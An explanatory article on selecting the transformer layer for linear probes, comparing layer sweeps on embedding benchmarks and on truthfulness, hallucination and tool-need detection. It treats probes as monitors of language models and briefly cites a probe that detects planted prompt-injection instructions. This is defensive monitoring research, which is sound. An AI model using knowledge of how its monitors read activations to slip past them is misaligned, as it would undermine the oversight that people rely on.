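# Choosing which transformer layer to read with a probe

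## Transformer layers, probes and layer sweeps

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of a neural network while the network's weights stay frozen. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. If a probe can use them to predict a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, then the activations contain information about that property in a form the probe can use. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), a probe needs only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input, which makes probes attractive as monitors for language models.

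A large language model computes its activations in a stack of layers, commonly several dozen. A probe usually takes its input from one of them, so someone has to choose which. Following one token through the model helps show what the options are.

### From token to prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right and predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, to get a vector of fixed length. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, this vector has 4,096 numbers. It is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later part of the model adds its output. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

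A layer, or block, has two parts. Self-attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the update as a plain sum, which in simplified notation is

h(0) = embedding of the token

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

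where a(l) is the attention output and m(l) the feedforward output, so that a(l) + m(l) is everything the block contributes. Each part works on a normalized copy of the stream (the same vector rescaled to a standard size) but adds its result to the original. After the last block, number L, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary:

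logits = U · norm(h(L))

The logits are scores, one per possible next token, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the unembedding and softmax together as the model's final readout.

Reading layer 20 means recording h(20), the residual stream after the twentieth block. Since h(21) is h(20) plus one block's output, neighbouring layers tend to hold much the same information. Only the last state feeds the unembedding directly, and training the model to predict the next token is one reason probes for other properties often perform worse on late layers than on middle ones.

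### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one state and converts it to a probability:

z = w · h(l) + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Logistic regression, the usual training method, finds the weights w and the offset b that make the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. For a state of 4,096 numbers, it fits 4,097 parameters. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a probe of this form to detect whether a model has encountered an instruction that an attacker planted in its input. The probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, and as Tsatsos notes, its score changes only when a state moves along w. A linear probe will therefore miss a property that no flat boundary separates, even where a larger classifier would find it.

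Researchers usually measure how well a probe does with two numbers, accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of examples the probe labels correctly at a fixed threshold, typically p = 0.5. AUROC (some papers write AUC) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy is 50%, because the probe mislabels the prompts that score 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is 0.75, because the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt.

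Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. AUROC does not detect this kind of failure because it measures only the ranking within a single collection.

With 4,097 quantities to fit and a few hundred examples, a probe can label its training data perfectly and still have learned nothing useful. Researchers therefore split their labelled examples into three sets. They fit w and b on the training set, compare layers and settings on the validation set, and compute the final score on the test set, which should play no part in any of those decisions. A random split is not always enough. Tsatsos's prompts include "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and because such contrasting prompts share alarming words, he holds out whole groups of them.

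All of these scores measure decodability, meaning how well a given kind of probe recovers a property from a layer. They do not show that the model uses the property. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which introduced the method, compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. It also gives a reason not to read too much into probe scores, because in a small, untrained digit-recognition network, the layers of random weights reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

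Testing whether a model uses the information a probe decodes requires a separate experiment: changing the activations and observing the output. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) showed that a probe can estimate how many tokens remain in a model's answer, which established only that this information is decodable. They then added the probe's direction to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at one layer, and the answers became longer or shorter accordingly.

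### Running a layer sweep

A layer sweep trains and scores a separate probe on every layer, or on a regular subset of layers. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reads every layer of a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state to detect made-up answers. Suppose a researcher has a model of this size and 1,000 labelled prompts, and uses 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing.

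Every token has its own stream, so the researcher first decides which token position to read. Tsatsos averages the states of the last eight tokens of the prompt, while *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) uses the last token of the model's response. The choice has to stay the same across the sweep, or differences between positions will be mistaken for differences between layers.

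Next, the program runs each prompt through the frozen model once. That single pass computes all 32 states, so the program only needs to save them. At two bytes per number, the whole collection takes up about 262 megabytes. Saving the states is worthwhile because reading them back can be much faster than recomputing them. Alain and Bengio could run roughly 100 images per second through their network but read 6,000 per second from stored features.

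The researcher then fits 32 probes to the training prompts, one at each layer, with the same settings throughout. Researchers commonly standardize the inputs first by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training set only. The researcher scores every probe on the validation prompts, plots the 32 scores against layer number, picks a layer, and scores only that layer's probe on the test prompts. Scoring all 32 on the test prompts and reporting the best score tends to give too high a figure.

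Some sweeps skip layers. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses every second layer from 9 to 31 in its 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on the grounds that states often change little between adjacent layers.

When probe accuracy is plotted against layer, the early layers often score low, and the score climbs as attention gathers context. The curve may then peak at a middle layer or level off into a plateau where a dozen layers do about equally well. It may also decline over the last few layers. On a plateau, the exact location of the maximum is mostly luck and nearly any choice will do, but a careless choice lowers accuracy when the curve has a sharp peak or a late decline.

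A probe with a true accuracy of 85%, scored on 200 prompts, has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Part of that error cancels when comparing neighbouring layers, because their probes are scored on the same prompts. But if one layer beats both of its neighbours by only a point, the difference is probably noise.

Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers often plot results against relative depth, a layer's position as a percentage of the total. Layer 20 is at 62.5% in a 32-layer model and at 25% in an 80-layer one. Some evidence supports comparing models this way. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from each layer of a shallow Qwen model to each layer of a deeper, independently trained one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. Both models came from one family, though, so layers at 60% depth in a Llama and a BERT may not correspond.

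### Why layer numbers disagree

"Layer 20" can refer to different states in different papers, partly because papers handle the embedding differently. Hugging Face's widely used software library returns the output of each layer "plus the optional initial embedding outputs" (*Transformers documentation*), so a 12-block model yields 13 states. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) follows the same scheme and numbers its L+1 layers from 0 to L. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts from 1 to L. Tsatsos leaves out the embedding but still starts from 0, so each label is one less than the number of blocks applied up to that point.

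The word "layer" can also refer to a point within a block. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) record the stream after both the attention step and the feedforward step. Under this scheme, the twelve layers of BERT-base, an older text model, become 26 numbered checkpoints.

| Numbering scheme | Range in a 32-block model | Label of the state after block 20 |
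|---|---|---|
| *LLM-based Embeddings* | 0 to 32 | 20 |
| *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* | 1 to 32 | 20 |
| Tsatsos | 0 to 31 | 19 |
| Vigneaux and colleagues | 0 to 65 | 41 |

Layers are easy to misnumber. In a probing lesson from the Carpentries Incubator's *Explainability methods*, a short layer sweep starts at state 0, the embedding, but labels it layer 1.

Percentages remove most, but not all, of this trouble. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) numbers the layers from 0 and converts a relative depth r to layer r/100 · (L−1), rounded down, where L is the number of layers. Its 0% is the state after the first block, which is at about 3% if one divides by L instead. The two schemes never differ by more than one layer.

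The last layer is also ambiguous, because one can read it before or after the final normalization. A GPT-2 user asked about this on the Hugging Face forum, in *Last layer hidden state*. Tsatsos checked the library's code for the Qwen2 and Llama models and found that it returns raw states up to the second-to-last block, but a normalized state for the last one. A sweep that loops over the library's output will thus compare 31 raw states with one normalized state.

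Vigneaux and colleagues measured how much normalization matters on GPT-2, using probes that reconstruct the grammatical structure of sentences. Normalization divides each token's vector by that vector's own spread. No fixed linear map can reproduce a division that changes from token to token, so in principle normalization could help or hurt a linear probe. The effect was slight. The best score was 0.7755 on raw states and 0.7741 on normalized ones, and the peak moved by one checkpoint. The gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest checkpoints, which any comparison of the last layer with the rest has to include.

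### The last layer as the default

Alain and Bengio developed layer-by-layer probing on image classifiers, and their results made the last layer look like the obvious one to read. Their largest examples were two networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and the probes had to predict those same classes. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first residual block, 57% after the twelfth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose from one block to the next only once, by one percentage point. The error also fell steadily with depth in the other network, Inception v3.

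Deeper layers can make information about the input easier for a linear probe to read, but they cannot add to it. Each layer of an image classifier computes its output from the layer before it, so the last layer can hold no more information about the picture than the first. (In a transformer, this argument applies to the whole sequence of states but not to a single token's state, because attention brings in information from other positions.) Training directly pushes the last layer to make the classes separable by a flat boundary, and Alain and Bengio regard any separability in earlier layers as a by-product.

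That explanation also limits how far the finding applies. Their probes predicted the same labels the networks were trained to predict. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so a probe for deception or sentiment predicts something the model wasn't trained on. Odonnat and colleagues similarly note that the final layer may well be optimal for a model with a single task but need not be for one that has to serve many.

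Odonnat and colleagues still describe reading the final layer as standard practice, and Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) say in *Layer by Layer* that people commonly assume it is the best layer to read. In their tests of language models, at least one intermediate layer usually did better than the final one, with average gains of up to 16%.

A probe can avoid the choice by reading every layer. Merzouk and colleagues mostly join the states of all layers into one long vector, which for Llama-3.1-8B gives the probe about 135,000 inputs instead of the 4,096 from a single layer. To steer the model, however, they had to pick one layer, and they chose layer 24 after trying three. Most probes read only one layer, and the best layer can change even when the model and the property stay the same. Tsatsos repeated his selection on eight overlapping portions of the same 450 prompts, and for Llama-3.1-8B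 the best layer ranged from 12 to 23 in his numbering.

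## Layer sweeps on text classification and embedding benchmarks

The broadest evidence on layer choice comes from public benchmarks, where researchers score every layer of several models on dozens of text tasks and average the results. In the main sweeps so far, some middle layer scored higher on average than the last one. The size of the advantage is disputed, with estimates ranging from about half a percentage point to 16 points.

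### Thirty-two English tasks

Skean and colleagues tested models from five families on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public collection for comparing text embeddings. An embedding here is one vector that represents a whole text, not the lookup table at a model's input. Pythia and Llama 3 are decoder-only transformers, and BERT is an older transformer that reads a text in both directions at once. Mamba carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention, so it is not a transformer. The LLM2Vec models are language models retrained to read in both directions and produce embeddings.

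The researchers used each layer's output as an embedding and ran all 32 tasks on it. Only ten of the tasks involve a probe in the usual sense. These are classification tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by intent or spotting toxic comments, for which MTEB's code fits a logistic regression to the embeddings. The other 22 train no classifier. Nine compare the similarity of two sentences' embeddings with human ratings of how close the sentences are in meaning. Six cluster texts, four rank candidate texts by relevance, and three test whether two texts match, for example as duplicate questions.

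An intermediate layer outperformed the final layer in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle of the model. The pattern held for small Pythia, Mamba and BERT models, so it does not depend on one architecture.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests five decoder-only models on the same 32 tasks. Four are much larger than the small models above: Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 7B (the number gives the parameters in billions). The fifth is the 410-million-parameter Pythia that Skean and colleagues used. In every case, scores peaked between 25% and 75% depth, where they were 10% to 20% higher than in the early and late layers.

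This replication only loosely supports a middle peak. A window from 25% to 75% covers half of a model's layers, so it would contain half of all peaks even if their positions were random. The 10% to 20% figure is a comparison with early and late layers in general, so it is a poor estimate of what a researcher loses by reading the last layer. The two teams were also not independent, since Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote both papers.

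Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer on four sets of multiple-choice questions and on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Accuracy again peaked in the middle layers, so the peak is not limited to tasks that compare embeddings by similarity. The probes were rough, trained with one pass over the data, the same learning rate for every layer and a single random seed. The researchers explain the peak by proposing that models use their depth in three phases.

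Similar results have been found beyond text. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) found that, across several kinds of data, task-relevant information does not simply increase with depth, and naively combining layers fails to recover it.

### Twenty-four multilingual tasks

Odonnat and colleagues reported much smaller gains. They tested nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 classification tasks from the multilingual edition of MTEB. The tasks cover 31 languages and include news topics in Swahili, sentiment in Hindi and court cases in Italian.

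All of these tasks use a probe. For each text, the researchers averaged the states of all tokens except special ones, such as the marker that opens a text. The benchmark's code then drew 8 to 16 training examples per label, fitted a logistic regression, scored it on the test set, and repeated this ten times with new draws. The researchers did this at eight points in every layer. The nine models have 284 layers in total, so the 24 tasks give 284 × 8 × 24 = 54,528 combinations of location and task. The residual stream after the block is one of the eight points and accounts for 6,816 of these combinations.

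The table gives each model's accuracy on the last layer's residual stream, averaged over the 24 tasks. The next column gives the change, in percentage points, from reading the residual stream at 60% depth instead. The last column gives the gain from the best-scoring combination of a layer and one of the eight points.

| Model | Last layer (%) | Change at 60% depth | Gain at best location |
|---|---|---|---|
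| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.8 |

In this sweep, where in the block to read mattered more than how deep. Reading the residual stream at 60% depth instead of at the last layer gained about 0.5 points on average and made one model worse. At the same depth, reading the output of the block's second normalization gained 2.4 points on average over the last layer's residual stream. This output, which is the input to the feedforward network, was the best location for eight of the nine models. The residual stream was never the best.

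Skean and colleagues' 16% and the 4.1 points for Qwen3 8B are both oracle gains, meaning that they compare the last layer with the location that scored best on the test data, which nobody could have known beforehand. Odonnat and colleagues acknowledge this and describe such figures as upper bounds among the locations they tried. For Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the 4.1-point gain comes from the best of 288 candidate locations.

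The 60% figure applies one depth to all nine models, so it is not an oracle gain in this sense and can be negative. The choice of 60% still involved some hindsight, because the team made it after finding that the best layers for the second normalization averaged that depth on the same test scores.

Skean and colleagues' figure is more fairly compared with the oracle gain within the residual stream alone. Odonnat and colleagues report that the best residual-stream layer recovers 39.3% of the average 2.9-point gain at the best location, so the residual-stream oracle gain is roughly 1.1 points. Comparing a fixed depth with a best case therefore explains part of the disagreement, but 1.1 points is still below the 2% to 16% range.

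### Which tasks gain from a middle layer

The average of 0.5 points combines large rises and falls. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy at 60% depth rose on 15 tasks and fell on nine. The largest rise was 8.9 points, on the sentiment of Polish reviews, and the largest fall was 5.4, on Italian court cases. The changes follow a pattern when the tasks are grouped by what their labels describe.

| Kind of label | Tasks | Tasks that rose | Average change (points) | Range |
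|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8 | 8 | +3.8 | +2.0 to +8.9 |
| Topic or category | 10 | 4 | −1.2 | −4.7 to +0.6 |
| Other (legal texts, sarcasm, clickbait, grammar) | 6 | 3 | −1.1 | −5.4 to +1.3 |

All of the average gain comes from sentiment tasks. On the other 16 tasks, moving to 60% depth lowered scores by about 1.1 points on average. The tasks were grouped this way after the results were known, so the pattern is tentative. The two larger Gemma models were an exception, losing accuracy on financial news sentiment. But scores on Polish reviews rose in all nine models, and scores on tweet topics fell in all nine, though by only 0.1 points in one. A possible reason is that a state geared to predicting the next word contains a lot of information about vocabulary, which indicates a text's topic better than its tone.

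The best layer to probe can depend on the model as much as on the label. On DBpedia, where the probe sorts encyclopedia entries into categories, the middle layer was 5 to 9 points worse in the three Qwen models and 1.5 to 2 points better in the three Llama models.

Small tasks add noise to the averages. Llama 3.2 1B is the only model whose average fell, and two tasks account for the fall. Its accuracy dropped by 19 points on Siswati news, which has 80 texts, and by 14.5 points on the Italian court cases, which have 221. Without these two tasks, the model's average change would be +0.4 instead of −1.1. Probes also fail on some tasks at every layer. On a Swedish test of whether a sentence is acceptable, they scored 50.2% at the last layer and 50.5% at 60% depth, about the same as guessing between two labels. Such tasks pull the average change toward zero.

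Across the 24 tasks, the changes have a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the tasks are a sample of all the tasks someone might care about, an average gain of 0.5 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Why the reported gains differ so much

The two main sweeps differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, and they have no tasks in common. Some explanations can still be checked against the published methods, and a few are inconsistent with them.

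Whether "16%" means percentage points or a relative increase affects the size of the gap between Skean and colleagues' gain and Odonnat and colleagues' results, but does not explain it. Skean and colleagues call their gain an "absolute improvement", which suggests points. The average scores they plot for three models lie roughly between 0.35 and 0.55, so a relative gain of 16% on a score of 0.45 would be about 7 points. That is still more than five times the largest change in the middle column of Odonnat and colleagues' results above. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give no unit for their 10% to 20%.

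Language does not seem to explain it either. Four of the 24 multilingual tasks are in English, and on those the middle layer scored an average of 0.7 points lower than the last layer. Four tasks is a small sample, but it shows no sign of larger gains on English texts.

Newer models might have better last layers, and this could be part of the explanation, since Skean and colleagues' most prominent results come from small models released by 2024, while the nine later models include families from 2025. Two facts count against it as the main cause. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model is in both the replication and the multilingual sweep (as version 3.1 in the latter), yet the middle layers' advantage looks very different in the two sweeps. Odonnat and colleagues also found that oracle gains grew with the number of parameters within the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, so small models would be expected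 to show smaller gains.

How a study averages over tasks could matter more. A study can choose a single best layer for each model and average that layer's scores over all tasks, or it can choose the best layer separately for each task and average the gains. The second method always gives a result at least as high. Odonnat and colleagues use the first method for their language models. Skean and colleagues' wording could describe either.

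In the multilingual results, choosing between the last layer and the one at 60% depth separately for each task, using the test scores, would raise the average gain over the nine models from 0.5 to at least 1.4 points. For Llama 3.2 1B, a loss of 1.1 points would become a gain of 1.4. A full sweep offers dozens of candidate layers rather than two, so choosing a layer per task could plausibly bring the multilingual figure up to the lower end of the 2% to 16% range, though hardly to the top.

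The most important difference is probably how the tasks are scored. Twenty-two of the 32 English tasks train no classifier, and many of them compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors. Cosine similarity uses the vectors unchanged, but a trained probe can learn to ignore whatever is irrelevant to its label. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 0.995, even though the difference between the two vectors has not changed. A linear probe trained on the shifted vectors would adjust its offset b and classify them exactly as before.

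A last layer whose states share a large common component would therefore do badly on similarity tasks even if a probe could read it well. If this happened, much of the 16% reflects the geometry of the last layer and is weak evidence about decodability. This is conjecture, because the reported range averages over all five kinds of task. Comparing the gains on the ten classification tasks with those on the other 22 would test it.

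Feature scaling affects comparisons between layers within a sweep more than comparisons between sweeps. Logistic regression in these benchmarks penalizes large weights, which the probe needs when a layer's activations are small. Standardizing every coordinate first removes most of this dependence on scale. Odonnat and colleagues standardized the inputs when they probed image models, but for text they followed the benchmark's protocol, which doesn't include this step. Since the size of the residual stream changes with depth, some layers may score better than others for reasons unrelated to what they encode.

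This could also explain why the second normalization scored so well. At the same 60% depth, it scored about 2 points higher than the residual stream, and it mainly rescales that stream. Vigneaux and colleagues' grammar probes had almost the same best scores on raw and normalized GPT-2 states, so it would be surprising if normalization revealed much new information here. Rerunning the residual-stream probes on standardized inputs would show how much of the 2-point gap remains.

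Pooling, which combines many token states into one vector, can also change the result. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in the middle layers of many models, the first token's vector grows to a thousand or more times its usual length. If a text has 100 tokens and the first one's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, its contribution to the average is at least 10 times as long as that of the other 99 combined, so the average consists mostly of a token that carries no information about the text.

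Odonnat and colleagues leave special tokens out of the average, which avoids this problem for models that put a marker at the start. Qwen models do not normally add one, so the oversized vector may belong to an ordinary word and stay in the average. Skean and colleagues say that they average over tokens for one of their entropy measures, but do not say whether they did so for the benchmark scores. If they averaged over all tokens, the middle layers would have been at a disadvantage, and the true gain would be larger than reported. If they used only the last token, the final layer might have suffered, because the model uses that token's state to predict the next one.

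The two baselines may be different states. Odonnat and colleagues recorded the last block's output directly, before the final normalization. In a conference talk, Skean and colleagues recommended getting middle layers from the Hugging Face library's list of hidden states. Tsatsos found that the last entry in this list is already normalized for Llama models. If Skean and colleagues used the list in their experiments, their last layer was normalized and Odonnat and colleagues' was not. Normalized states scored better than raw ones at every depth in the multilingual sweep, so this would have narrowed Skean and colleagues' gap.

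The most likely explanation is that similarity tasks and hindsight cause most of the difference, though the effect of pooling is unknown. A study could settle this by running both sets of tasks on the same models, with standardized inputs and one pooling rule.

### From a benchmark average to a new property

Benchmark sweeps can show which layers make labels easiest to read on average, for a given set of tasks and a given procedure. There is fairly good evidence that performance peaks in the middle half of the model far more often than at the end, and that the last layer is a poor choice for sentence similarity and probably for sentiment.

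These results are much less help to someone with one new property and one model. Given the standard deviation of 3.2 points, moving from the last layer to 60% depth could plausibly change accuracy by anything from −6 to +7 points on a new task similar to the 24 in the multilingual sweep. The range for a single model is wider still, because each of the 24 changes is an average over nine models.

The procedure also limits the comparison. With 8 to 16 examples per label, a two-label task trains a probe on as few as 16 texts, while each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. A layer can score best because the label lines up with a few dominant directions, which a probe can learn from few examples. Another layer might hold the same information in weaker directions and score as well with several hundred examples, which many probe builders have. These tasks also all use one vector for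 the whole text, whereas a monitor may have to judge a single token in the middle of an answer.

In their talk, Skean and colleagues advise people to test the layers between 20% and 70% depth on their own tasks, and do not recommend a particular layer. Skean also mentions that using a middle layer saves memory, because if the best layer of a 32-layer model is layer 18, only the first 18 have to be loaded. A probe that runs separately from the model it monitors therefore needs less memory when it reads a middle layer, even if that layer only matches the last one in accuracy.

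## Layer sweeps for truthfulness, hallucination and safety

A monitor usually detects one property, such as whether a statement is false or whether a web page contains a planted instruction, so sweeps on that property are more useful than benchmark averages for choosing its layer. The best layer for telling true statements from false ones was 64% to 80% of the way through every model tested. For detecting planted instructions, the best layer ranged from the second of 32 layers in one model to one of the last two of 93 in another.

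### True and false statements

Wu and Wei (2026) ran the most precise of these sweeps in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They probed all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained each probe on 100,000 labelled statements. Each probe was a logistic regression on the state of the prompt's last token.

The statements come in pairs built from Wikidata5M, a public collection of facts. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and its false partner ends with "United States Marine Corps" instead. The replacement is the true answer for somebody else, so the false statement looks equally plausible. Wu and Wei also put each kind of fact, such as birthplaces or military branches, entirely in either the training or the test data, so they test a probe only on kinds of fact it wasn't trained on.

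Pairing matters for a layer sweep because many publicly available safety datasets are too easy. On 14 of them, a classifier given only which words a text contains reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. A sweep on such data could look flat because probes at any depth can use vocabulary to predict the label. With the paired statements, probes on the first layer performed close to chance.

Wu and Wei measure error as 1 − AUROC, the share of true–false pairs that a probe ranks in the wrong order. The table shows the best layer for each model and how much it reduces error compared with the last layer.

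| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers after it | Error saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 8 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 10 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 9 | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 9 | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 17 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 19 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 16 | 0.018 |

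At every model size, the error was lowest before the last layer and then rose again. The gap in error between the last layer and the best one shrinks as models grow, though not with every increase in size. The last layer misorders about eight more pairs per hundred than the best layer in the 0.5B model, and fewer than two more in the 72B model.

Total error also falls with model size, so the smaller savings in large models don't necessarily mean that their last layers are better suited to probing. In Wu and Wei's fitted curves, the error of this kind of probe is about 0.077 for the 32B model, and each doubling of model size multiplies it by 0.82. That gives errors of about 0.26 for the 0.5B model and 0.06 for the 72B one. Adding the savings back gives last-layer errors of roughly 0.34 and 0.08, so the best layer removes about a quarter of the last layer's error in both models and, by the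 same estimate, 19% to 32% in the five sizes between them.

These percentages are rough because the fitted errors assume a million labels, while the savings are based on 100,000. Still, they suggest that the gap shrinks mainly because larger models leave less error to remove. Someone monitoring a large model loses little AUROC by reading the last layer, but could still remove a good part of the remaining error by reading an earlier one.

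The savings should be treated as oracle gains, because Wu and Wei mark the best layer on each error curve and mention no separate data for choosing it. Luck probably accounts for little of the savings, though. The main test set has 36,000 statements, so an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.002 if the statements are independent. If the sweep used this set, even the smallest saving is several times larger than that error.

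The choice of facts is a bigger source of uncertainty, because the test set covers only some of the 37 kinds of fact and the best layer could be different for others. In two of the test categories, the wording also partly reveals the answer. For given names, a classifier given a single statement reached an AUROC of 0.85, presumably because names like "Genichi" and "Gen'ichi" resemble each other.

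The full sweep also covers only factual truth and only base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Wu and Wei ran five other tasks, including jailbreaks and policy violations, but for those they tried the single-layer probe at only a few depths, usually 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. The band from 64% to 80% may therefore not apply to other safety properties.

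The choice of token position can matter as much as the choice of layer. With 10,000 labels, a probe that learned how to weight the last 64 tokens had 0.025 to 0.046 less error than one that read only the last token. With 100 labels, the probe that read only the last token did better.

### Wrong answers

A hallucination probe classifies answers that the model itself produces, whereas the statements in the truth sweep were written by researchers. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, count an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong. They mainly propose inserting a few trained vectors into the model's input to make errors easier to detect, but they also compare layers.

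The experiments used three Qwen3 models and three sets of questions. TriviaQA has questions with short factual answers, GSM8K has school mathematics problems that the model solves step by step, and MedQA has multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The probe reads the model's state either just before the model starts to answer or at the second-to-last token of the completed answer.

The table gives the median best layer for each model across the three question sets, and for each question set across the three models.

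| Model or question set | Depth, before answering | Layers after it | Depth, after answering | Layers after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B (28 layers) | 68% | 9 | 68% | 9 |
| Qwen3 8B (36 layers) | 69% | 11 | 69% | 11 |
| Qwen3 32B (64 layers) | 83% | 11 | 89% | 7 |
| TriviaQA | 58% | 15 | 68% | 15 |
| GSM8K | 69% | 11 | 69% | 9 |
| MedQA | 83% | 9 | 89% | 3 |

Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that distance from the end is a more consistent guide to the best layer than relative depth. Across the three model sizes, the best layer was always 7 to 11 layers from the end, while its relative depth ranged from 68% to 89%. But this conclusion depends on the 32B model alone, because the two smaller models have similar numbers of layers and fit either rule. If relative depth had stayed at 69%, the 32B model's best layer would have been 44, but the median best layers were 53 and 57.

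Across Wu and Wei's seven models, by contrast, the best layer's relative depth stayed between 64% and 80%, while the number of layers after it ranged from 8 to 19. Their 32B model also has 64 layers, and its best layer was 45. Counting ten layers back from the end would have given layer 54. Neither a fixed relative depth nor a fixed distance from the end fits both sweeps, so the best layer in a small model is only a rough guide to where to look in a large one.

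The question set affected the location of the best layer more than model size did. Between MedQA and TriviaQA, the best layer's median distance from the end varied from 3 to 15 layers. However, each median comes from only three sweeps. In one of the three for MedQA, the linear probe on the 0.6B model scored 0.514, which is close to guessing, so the location of its best layer is mostly chance.

Mrykhin and Malykh picked the linear probe's layer for their main results on 1,000 validation answers and scored the probe on separate test answers, so the layer choice did not inflate the reported AUROC. They do not specify which data the layer curves come from. A best layer chosen on 1,000 answers would still be imprecise. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.015, which is enough to move the apparent peak several layers when the curve is flat.

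Hallucination may also not be a single property that a layer can encode. In Gemma 3 12B, linear probes trained on two of the question sets and tested on the third had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.57. A probe that detects wrong trivia answers may use different information from one that detects wrong medical answers, and there is little reason to expect both kinds to peak at the same depth.

### Whether an agent needs a tool

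An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as calling a calculator or a search engine. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model needs a tool for a given task. They first had each model answer without tools, and labelled a tool as necessary wherever the answer was wrong. The label is therefore close to the one for hallucination.

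The tasks range from arithmetic and factual questions to tracing what code does. The researchers trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250, reading the last token of the prompt. They compared the middle layer, the last layer and all layers joined into one vector. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Model | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.894 |
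| Qwen3 4B | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.920 | 0.929 | 0.957 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.927 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.936 |

The middle layer beat the last in four of the six models, but on average it was ahead by only 0.0015. If the two layers were equally good, one of them would still win at least four times out of six fairly often, so this result is no evidence for the middle layer. Both layers were chosen by position alone, so no search over layers could have inflated either score.

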